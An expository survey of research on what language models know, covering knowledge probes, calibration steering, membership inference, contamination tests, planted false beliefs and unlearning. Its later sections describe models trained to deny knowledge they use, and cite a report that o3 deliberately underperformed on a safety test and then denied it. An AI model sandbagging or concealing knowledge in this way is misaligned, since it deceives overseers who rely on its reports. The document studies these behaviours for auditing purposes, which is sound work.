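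For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the right answers to most of these questions must have been very improbable. But in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it, so someone who judged the model by its answers would conclude that it didn't know these facts. The share was 7.2% on a stricter count that also required the right answer to have a probability below 1%.

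Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, a modest gain. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer, so sampling missed much of the hidden knowledge.

### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on right and wrong answers might learn which kinds of answer tend to be right, instead of detecting what the model knows. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training set and chose kinds of question whose answers are hard to guess. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to detect the model's knowledge. A linear probe also has little capacity to store facts, and it can't contain the maker of a bus that its training data never mentioned.

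Another common control is to train a second probe on random labels. In *Reasoning Theater*, such a probe scored 28%, compared with 88% for the flexible probe trained on the true labels. The paper takes this as evidence that its probes read information out of the network without doing further computation. That conclusion seems too strong. No probe trained on random labels should be able to predict the answers to new questions, however much computation it can do, so its low score doesn't show how much computation the other probe did.

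*Inside-Out* trained its probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers, whereas P(True) relied on a prompt alone. A fairer comparison would give the output scores similar help, such as training a model to judge answers, which might close part of the gap. The formal definition of hidden knowledge also requires the internal score to beat every possible output score, but the experiment included only three. It used a single wording of each question.

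The results are still hard to dismiss. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence often followed the answer a model favoured rather than the right one. A probe of that kind would have ranked "BMW" first. In the cases where the right answer never appeared, the probe had to rank it above the answers the model preferred. Luck can't easily explain the results either, because with 100 different wrong answers to a question, a random ranking would put the right one first only about 1% of the time.

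### Signals of accuracy and stated confidence

Even if a network contains information about whether its answers are right, its stated confidence often doesn't reflect that information. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why, using three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters.

One probe was trained to predict the model's accuracy on each question, measured as the share of 50 answers that were right, from the network's activity before the model began to answer. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. A separate probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions.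 The two directions were nearly at right angles, so pushing the network's activity towards higher stated confidence hardly moves it along the accuracy direction.

Two probes at right angles can still give related readings if the activity tends to vary along both directions together. Miao and Ungar therefore compared larger sets of ten directions for each signal, and these were almost as far apart as random sets. They found some overlap when they instead took the difference in average activity between questions with high and low stated confidence and compared it with the same difference for high and low accuracy. The similarity between these two differences reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

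They call this fall "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing it. But their prompt asks the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, so the instruction to solve it may have caused the fall.

To make stated confidence match accuracy, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question. They then added enough of the confidence direction to the network's activity to produce that target on average. On a set of mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The error therefore fell by a factor of about 3.4 to 10.6, although the paper summarises the range as 4 to 7.

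This is good evidence that the models contained usable information about their accuracy that their stated confidence left out. It is weaker evidence that a model "knows" when it is wrong, because the target came from a probe that the researchers had trained and adjusted on problems with known answers. They could have reported the probe's reading directly, without using the model's stated confidence. The calibration figures also use the average of 50 confidence statements per question, while a user normally sees one. The test covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show that the same probe would give sensible targets for questions about treaty dates.

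### Familiar names and the decision to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced one way a model can misjudge what it knows. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing. Friedman and Duede explain that researchers using this method replace parts of the network with simpler parts that imitate them. The simpler parts contain features, units of activity that people can often interpret, and researchers can follow how one feature strengthens or weakens another.

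Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks the model a question. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress this default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name is familiar and the default is suppressed. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This is evidence that the features help to control whether the model answers.

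The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers. A famous king's name could have the same effect in a question about an obscure treaty. The circuit also limits what a test with invented treaties can show, since a model may decline to answer because the names are unfamiliar but still make up treaty dates when it recognises the states involved. These findings come from a few prompts to one older model, and the simplified parts used to study the network only approximate it.

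### Whether internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that measurements like these can't establish that a model believes something without much more evidence about how the model behaves in varied situations. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like a belief, this acceptance can be coherent and guide how she reasons and acts in court. But a belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe tested on a list of plain statements can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

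Another worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for. In Othello-GPT, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the pieces "black" and "white" or relative to the player whose turn it was. The choice of labels might matter as much when probing for truth.

Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can guide internal research. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields so as not to jam each other's signals. Researchers first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce a narrower signal. When they used such signals in experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the conversation, the available tools and the practical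 stakes. They cite a study by Geng and colleagues in which models' stated views and choices both shifted after the models had read or debated at length.

Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside the network answer much of this objection. They argue that a model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to its beliefs, and that researchers can inspect the network, edit it and restart it from the same state as often as they like. *Inside-Out* adds an example in which counting 1,000 answers would not have revealed certain facts, because the models never produced them.

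Researchers could combine the two approaches. They could ask about a treaty in an ordinary conversation, in a game that assumes a false date, and in a case where an error would have serious consequences, and read the same probe each time. If the reading stayed the same while the answers changed, that would suggest the probe was tracking belief rather than acceptance. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but say that designing suitable data for such a test is a research task of its own. Their objection therefore holds against anyone who takes a probe's reading alone as proof of belief, but is weaker against studies that also change the network's internal activity and check the effect on what the model does.

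### Which models outsiders can measure

Outsiders can't make any of these measurements on most closed models. They would need access to the network's internal activity, either to read it with a probe or to change it by steering. Even the answer probabilities that *Inside-Out* uses are usually unavailable. Anthropic could trace circuits in Claude because it had the network. Outsiders have to rely on what a closed model's developer publishes, or study open-weight models and assume that the closed one is similar.

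That assumption is risky. Gekhman and colleagues, like Miao and Ungar, tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and both groups mention this as a limitation. Even among the three similarly sized models in *Inside-Out*, the gap between internal and output knowledge ranged from 14% to 57%, so an outsider who measured it in those three would have little basis for predicting it in a fourth.

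## Evidence about what was in the training data

An outsider cannot tell from a model's answers or its internal activity whether it got a date from an encyclopedia, a hobbyist's page or a test's answer key. But developers publish a little about the training text, and researchers have devised tests that estimate from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in it.

### What developers publish

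Documentation for a commercial model usually covers the training data in a paragraph. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, mentions public web pages collected up to March 2025, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated. It doesn't list the pages. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was slow to release its documentation for Gemini 2.5.

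The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. According to Wan, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, which added questions about data acquisition and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies tended to score poorly on data in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

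Two laws now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In it, developers name the largest public datasets and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies may list fewer). California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

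Suppose both summaries confirm that a developer scraped a large history website. A user who wants to know about an obscure treaty still can't tell which of the site's pages survived filtering, how many copies remained, or what date they gave for the treaty. If the date came from a hobbyist's site outside the top 10%, the summary may not mention that site. A named public dataset is more helpful because anyone can search it for the treaty, although the developer may have used only part of it.

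### Probability as a sign of exposure

Membership inference tries to fill this gap. Researchers call a text that was in the training data a member, and look for signs of membership in how the model handles the text. Training raises the probability of the texts it uses, so a member should be somewhat more probable than a similar text that was not in the data. The simplest score is the average log-probability of a text's *L* tokens:

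$$LL(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This score mostly measures how predictable a text is. A standard legal disclaimer will score well even if that exact copy was never in the training data, and an unusual poem may score badly even if it was included.

A method called Min-K% is meant to reduce this problem by averaging the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20%. In the sentence "The envoys signed the treaty in a disused salt warehouse", any competent model will assign a high probability to "the" before "treaty", but it should assign a low one to "salt" unless the sentence was in the training data. In a ten-token text, the score depends on the two least probable tokens. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 give a score of −3.5, while 0.001 and 0.004 give −6.2, which is weaker evidence that the text was in the training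 data.

Min-K% needs the probability of a text chosen by the researcher, which closed models seldom provide. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only what the model writes. They give it the first half of a text and collect 50 or 100 continuations. For each one, they calculate what share of the real second half lies in word sequences above a minimum length that also occur in the continuation. If the real second half has 40 words and 10 of them lie in such sequences, the coverage is 25%. They then combine the results, for instance by taking the highest coverage.

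On extracts from books, this method separated presumed members from newer books with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 for three GPT-3.5 models. The results on Wikipedia were more mixed. One test set, WikiMIA-24, takes its members from articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after 1 March 2024. For a harder set, Hallinan and colleagues paired two versions of the same article summary, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The table gives the AUROC on both sets.

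| Method and model | Different articles | Two versions of one article |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K%, LLaMA-65B | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| N-gram coverage, LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, most of the apparent success disappeared once both texts were about the same subject. Articles from before 2017 and after March 2024 differ in topic and style, and a method can detect those differences without detecting whether the model was trained on an article. Das and colleagues demonstrated this problem with classifiers that did not use the model but still beat the published methods on several test sets. The harder set may instead understate a method's success, since a model trained on an article's 2016 version has also learned much of the wording in its 2024 version.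 The steady results for LLaMA-65B and GPT-3.5 Instruct suggest that n-gram coverage detects a real but weak trace of training.

### Estimating probabilities from written answers

Another way round the missing probabilities is to estimate them. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, go through a text one word at a time. They show the model everything before the word, ask for the next word repeatedly, and count how often it gives the right one. Similar words earn partial credit, according to

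$$K = \exp\left(\frac{\text{similarity} - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

When *τ* is 0.1, an exact match counts as 1, a word with a similarity of 0.9 as 0.37, and a word with a similarity of 0.5 as less than 0.01. If four of ten replies give the right word, two give a word with a similarity of 0.9, and the rest are unrelated, the estimated probability is about 0.47. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over all the words gives an estimate of *LL*.

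On its own, this estimate is hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59 for the open-weight model Pythia-6.9B on short Wikipedia extracts. Niu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with other texts placed in front of the extract, in one run seven known members and in another seven known non-members. Their final score is

$$S = \frac{LL_{\text{after non-members}} - LL_{\text{after members}}}{LL_{\text{alone}}}$$

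They find that putting non-members before an extract tends to lower its probability more if the extract is a member. If an extract scores −2.0 alone, −2.6 after non-members and −2.0 after members, *S* is 0.3. Higher values suggest membership. Scoring extracts this way raised the AUROC for Pythia-6.9B to 0.85.

On three commercial models, the method had an AUROC of 0.66 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the non-members, it caught 22%, 37% and 67% of the members respectively. Testing each model took more than 230,000 requests for 240 extracts, about 1,000 per extract, and cost between $78 and $267.

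These figures are striking for models that return only text, but they don't show that the method can check any given page. With so few extracts, the 5% threshold depends on five or six non-members. The membership labels for the commercial models are assumptions, because the developers haven't published their data. The method also needs good examples to place before the text being tested. When Niu and colleagues swapped six of the fourteen labels for Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC fell to 0.49. Correctly labelled examples of computer code gave only 0.57, while artificial examples gave 0.75.

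Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*, train a classifier on a few texts already known to be in or out of the training data. They suggest famous books as examples of included texts and unpublished manuscripts as examples of excluded ones. Neither resembles, for example, a web page about an obscure treaty, so an outsider would have little reason to trust the classifier on such a page.

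### The missing comparison

If one of these methods flags the hobbyist's page, she needs to know the method's false alarm rate to judge how strong that evidence is. This is the chance that it would have flagged the page even if the page had not been in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. Doing so would require training other versions of the same model without the page, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money for that.

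Measuring a method's false alarm rate on other texts doesn't establish its rate for the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that, by luck, half of all models trained without it would predict well, while every other text absent from training is hard to predict. A researcher who tests the method on those other texts will find no false alarms, although the true rate for the text she cares about is 50%.

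Some researchers reply that one can at least choose comparable texts. Meeus and colleagues took scientific papers from the month before a model's knowledge cutoff and the month after it, so the two groups hardly differed in age. This removes much of the bias, but it works only for texts from those few weeks. The developer may also have collected its papers a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data.

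Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. However, the drafts may be less polished. Other websites also quote or retell published articles, so a model can assign an article's wording a higher probability without having trained on the article itself.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much depends on the missing comparison. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Because AI2 publishes the training data and its order, they could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining almost exactly, changing only about 0.2% of the text. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They then compared the resulting model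 with AI2's own, which was trained without these insertions.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one of each pair inserted once. Insertion raised a document's average log-probability per token by 0.0221 relative to its partner's, making each token about 2% more probable on average. The effect was small but consistent, as the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

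Without the twin, Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.53 on these matched documents, and the best score of its kind reached 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Comparing each document's probability in the two models raised the AUROC to 0.77. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the comparison caught only 3.8% of members. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, it would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

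Detection rates varied by document type. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type, they caught 52% of short posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Larger models may retain more than this one, but Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models with up to a billion parameters and still found an AUROC below 0.7 in practical settings.

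Collections are easier to detect than single documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, with the twin as the comparison, 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the data, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test needs 14 pairs with a model that AI2 had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published model from before the final stage. An outsider studying a closed model has none of these models for comparison.

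She would also need well-chosen non-members. Scientific papers that were never inserted gained 0.042 per token just because the model had trained on other papers, nearly twice the 0.023 that inserting a paper added. Without matched non-member papers, she could mistake this general shift for proof that a particular collection was in the data, and adding more papers wouldn't correct the mistake.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of wrong identifications in a whole set instead of proving each one, which is sensible for an auditor with thousands of texts. But the guarantee still depends on having suitable non-members, and it may leave little to report. When Banaei and colleagues limited false identifications to 5% and compared average probabilities with the twin's, they could not identify any members under one common threshold.

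### Marks planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the missing comparison. One is a canary, a random string that an author hides in a page before publishing it. If the hobbyist adds a random nine-digit number to his treaty page, he can later compare the model's probability for that number with its probabilities for the alternatives. If the true number ranks among the top *k* of *N* equally likely numbers, the false alarm rate is at most

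$$\frac{k}{N}$$

A rank in the top 1% therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever else was in the training data, because he chose the number at random and nothing else on the web depends on it.

A watermark works similarly. The author uses a secret random rule to favour certain words, then tests whether a model trained on the text also uses them more often. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. The remaining option is to make the model reproduce a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This can work for texts already online, but only if the model has memorised them. Few pages about treaties contain a canary or a watermark, so those two methods are more useful to authors who plan ahead than to a user with a question about an existing page.

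### The order of test questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses the order of a published test's questions to check for contamination, meaning that the model trained on the test. Many tests come as a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that did may have learned which question follows which.

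The researcher puts all the questions in their published order, reads the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and repeats this for 99 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability of the 100, then

$$p = \frac{1}{100}$$

This is the chance of such a result if the model had never been exposed to the order. If four of the random orders beat the published one, the chance is 5%. She doesn't need a twin model, because the random orders contain the same questions and so are equally difficult. The 1% isn't the probability that the model is uncontaminated, though. Someone who tests 100 clean models should expect about one to fail.

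Oren and colleagues report that a refined version can detect a test of 1,000 questions in the training data of models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters, even if the test appeared there only a few times. When they applied it to five public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination.

A clean result is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the method would miss questions that the model trained on in shuffled order or scattered across forum posts. The method also gives false alarms if the published order is itself systematic, such as from easy to hard or by date. A failed test shows that the model was exposed to the file, but not that it memorized any particular answer in it.

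The same reasoning can link one model to another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model derives from one whose training order is known. Models tend to give higher probability to texts from late in training, so a derived model's probabilities should still follow the original order. The researchers tested over 40 models adapted from the open Pythia and OLMo families. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most a one in 100 million chance of matching the order so strongly. If a commercial chatbot turned out to derive from OLMo, outsiders could search much of its training text. The main version of the test needs the model's probabilities, but the researchers note that these can be estimated from its written output.

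### Knowledge cutoffs

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but this date may only mark the latest text in the training data. The model's knowledge may not extend that far, though users tend to assume it does. Researchers therefore also estimate an effective cutoff, the date that the model's behaviour reflects.

Researchers can estimate a model's effective training cutoff by asking it about dated events, month by month. Suppose a model with a stated cutoff of December 2025 correctly answers 80% of questions about each month up to June, 45% about July to September, and 5% about later months. Its effective cutoff for these events is in the summer, and the exact date depends on the accuracy the researcher requires. A model can also infer some outcomes, such as the winner of a one-sided election, so correct answers about the last few months don't always show that those events were in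 the training data.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability a model assigned to successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles, and looked for the month that matched best. That month often differed from the model's stated cutoff. The researchers traced the difference to large amounts of old text in new collections of web pages, and to near-identical copies that developers had failed to remove. If a collection from 2024 holds one current copy of a page and 30 copies from 2021, the model will learn mostly the 2021 version.

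The effective cutoff can therefore vary by topic. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may collect one newspaper's website in 2022 and other sources a year later. Football results appear in thousands of articles within hours, but a new finding about an old treaty may take years to reach more than a few pages. If historians corrected the treaty's date from 1687 to 1688 a year before the stated cutoff, a chatbot might still answer 1687, because nearly all the pages about the treaty in its training data would predate the correction.

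A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff date. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledges using some later data in both pretraining and post-training, and that developers may update a model without changing its official cutoff. An outsider who asks about events after that date therefore can't assume the model is forecasting.

### Counting facts in public data

Researchers can search the training data of a model such as OLMo instead of inferring what was in it. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training text for their candidate documents and removed 156 that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it. This search could miss paraphrases and shorter passages, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run a similar one on the training data of GPT or Claude.

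Facts are harder to count than passages because one fact can be worded in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For the treaty, these would be documents that name both the treaty and 1687. They compared the counts with the accuracy of models whose training data they could search. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten matching documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

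This correlation could have another cause, because widely discussed facts may also be easier to infer or tend to come up in easier questions. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the matching questions fell. That makes it much more likely that frequency itself improves accuracy.

The counts are still imperfect, because a document can mention the treaty and 1687 without connecting them, and another can imply the date without stating it. Forty documents with the right year might be enough if no others mention the treaty, but not if 60 others give 1678. A researcher with the data can count the documents that give right and wrong years. They can also count the facts that appear only once, which is needed to calculate the bound on base models' errors.

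### From exposure to knowledge

A model does not necessarily know what was in its training data. In the experiment with OLMo, one exposure to a document had only a small effect, and part of it had faded by the end of training. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training steps, at most 21% of the peak effect remained. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and 32 copies of a scientific paper roughly doubled the probability of each token.

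These are averages over whole documents, and a model might learn a striking date from one reading while forgetting the sentences around it. Banaei and colleagues measured the probability of the text, not answers to questions about it. A model that can continue a sentence about the treaty may still fail when a user asks the question in reverse, as happened in the tests of reversed statements.

A model can know something even if the obvious source was missing from its training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer that removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its data. The model would still learn a great deal about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites. It would probably even assign the real text a higher probability than a version with the hero renamed Leo Osborne. In one lawsuit, authors offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence that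 OpenAI had trained it on them, but a model could have learned to summarise the books from web pages about them.

For a single fact, the exact text matters even less. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) asks whether "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter" should count as a member if only "Harry Potter drew his wand" was in the data. The difference may matter for copyright, but a model could learn who drew the wand from either sentence. The paper finds that membership tests remain unreliable even when close variants count as members, partly because someone can cause a false result by planting other text in the data.

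Suppose the developer confirmed that the hobbyist's page was in the training data, and the chatbot gave the same date as the page. Someone would still have to retrain the model without the page to find out whether the page caused the chatbot to give that date.

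## Experiments that plant, hide or withhold knowledge

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without a particular web page, but researchers can run similar experiments on models they control. They can plant a false claim, train a model to hide knowledge it uses, or keep a subject out of the training text. Because they know what they taught the model and what they left out, they can check whether questions, probes or the model's stated confidence lead to the right conclusion about what it knows.

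### Planting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false claims in language models, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). They then measured how deeply the models held these claims, using 24 of them in the main tests.

The researchers compared three methods of planting a false claim in a model, mostly using the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they stated the claim in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written. For weight editing, they changed selected weights so that the model completed a phrase about the best baking temperature with 450°F instead of 350°F. Synthetic document finetuning started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model wrote news articles, textbooks and academic papers that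 fitted this world, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test whether the models used a claim in related reasoning, the researchers gave them tasks that never mentioned it. For the baking temperature, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. Models usually applied the false claim after prompting or document training, but rarely after weight editing.

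The researchers also challenged the models. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false claim, but models trained on the documents usually didn't, and some defended it with details from the invented world.

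Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case it noted that people commonly recommend 350°F but still settled on the planted 450°F. These models defended claims that rested entirely on invented documents, so a model's ability to defend a claim is weak evidence that the claim is well founded.

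Slocum and colleagues then examined the network's internals with a standard truth probe trained on ordinary facts. The probe classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did this whether the claims were planted by prompting or by training on documents, although prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. Friedman and Duede warned about this confusion between believing a claim and accepting it for the purposes of a conversation. When a probe classifies a claim as true, the model may only be following its instructions.

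In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects on which they planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, with the planted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining subject. If the probe still classifies a planted falsehood as true, that falsehood closely resembles genuine knowledge inside the network. The table shows how the results of document training varied with the claim's plausibility.

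| Type of false claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | usually held | missed all |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | usually held | missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually held | mostly detected |
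| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | less reliable | mostly detected |

Claims about events after the cutoff are the easiest to plant, because nothing in the training data contradicts them, but they are also the least informative. The researchers chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so even the unedited model often rated the false version as more likely.

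Models trained on egregious errors behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from the other about whether the model believed the law.

The stricter probe's successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the planted falsehoods, because the probe may have detected something other than falsehood. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that. Slocum and colleagues included planted true facts partly to rule out such explanations, but they accept that some may remain.

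Planting can also fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had a language model rewrite thousands of biology texts to contain errors, and added the results to another model's training data. They hoped the errors would make it harder to teach that model the correct facts later, but found no convincing benefit, and the model's score on a test of the correct facts often rose. They suspect that the texts taught the model enough biological vocabulary to guess better, and that rewriting each text separately never gave it a coherent set of false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, had based all the documents for a claim on one detailed description.

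### Models that use a fact and deny knowing it

A chatbot that says it doesn't know something may lack the fact, or it may have learned to deny having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they know it:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never write it.
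- User Gender models give advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, and deny knowing the user's gender.
- Secret Side Constraint models receive a request together with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. They follow both but won't reveal the instruction.

The word "gold" never appears in the first Taboo model's training conversations, and no training example states the user's gender. The models had to infer the word and the gender from examples consistent with them.

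The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. They asked the Taboo models to give hints about a word of their choice, tested the Secret Side Constraint models on new encoded instructions, and gave the User Gender models questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained models did much better than the original models, and about as well as the originals did with the secret in the prompt.

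A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what sort of secret to look for and given a single exchange with the audited model, plus whatever a given method had extracted. When the audited model had refused to answer a direct question, the refusal itself revealed nothing about the secret.

With the best text-only methods, the auditor found the user's gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Some of these methods need more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat service allows. Methods that read the network's internal activity also helped with these two families, but less. Nearly every method did poorly on the Taboo word.

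Cywiński and colleagues explain the internal methods' weaker results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, which may leave little trace of the secret to read. These methods helped more reliably when the model was doing a task that required the secret. Anyone looking inside a network for a treaty's date should therefore look both when the model is asked for the date and when it is working on a problem that depends on it.

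How strongly a model's denial suggests that it doesn't know a fact depends on how likely it would be to deny knowing the fact if it did. Suppose a model that doesn't know a fact denies knowing it 95% of the time, and a model that knows it does so 5% of the time. If an outsider initially thinks both cases are equally likely, a denial should make her 95% confident that the model doesn't know the fact. But if developers have trained the model to conceal the fact, so that it would deny knowing it 90% of the time even if it did, the same denial should raise her confidence only from 50% to 51%. Without details of the post-training, she can't tell which case is closer to hers.

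Such denials also occur in models that were not trained for this experiment. Cywiński and colleagues cite a report by Schoen and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it.

### Filtered data and suppressed knowledge

A developer that doesn't want a model to know about a subject can remove it from the training text or train the finished model to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches using biology knowledge that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They also trained a model on the full data and then applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the network's internal activity on a chosen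 subject and is meant to preserve it on others.

On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four options would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance on it.

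Filtering and suppression were similarly effective on these questions, so a user would have had trouble telling the two types of model apart just by asking questions, though other tests did distinguish them.

| Test | Filtered model | Suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | does poorly | does poorly |
| After more training on unrelated articles | still does poorly | knowledge returns quickly |
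| With the answer in a passage in the prompt | does well | does poorly |
| After more training on the subject, with the passage | does well | does well |

The test with unrelated articles is the best evidence that suppression left the knowledge in place. The extra training more likely undid the suppression than taught the model some biology, because the filtered model trained on the same articles and didn't improve.

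The filtered models lacked the knowledge but could use it when a passage in the prompt supplied it. The suppressed models still had much of the knowledge but often failed to pick out an answer that was in the prompt. If a model fails to answer even with the source in the prompt, its knowledge may therefore be suppressed rather than missing.

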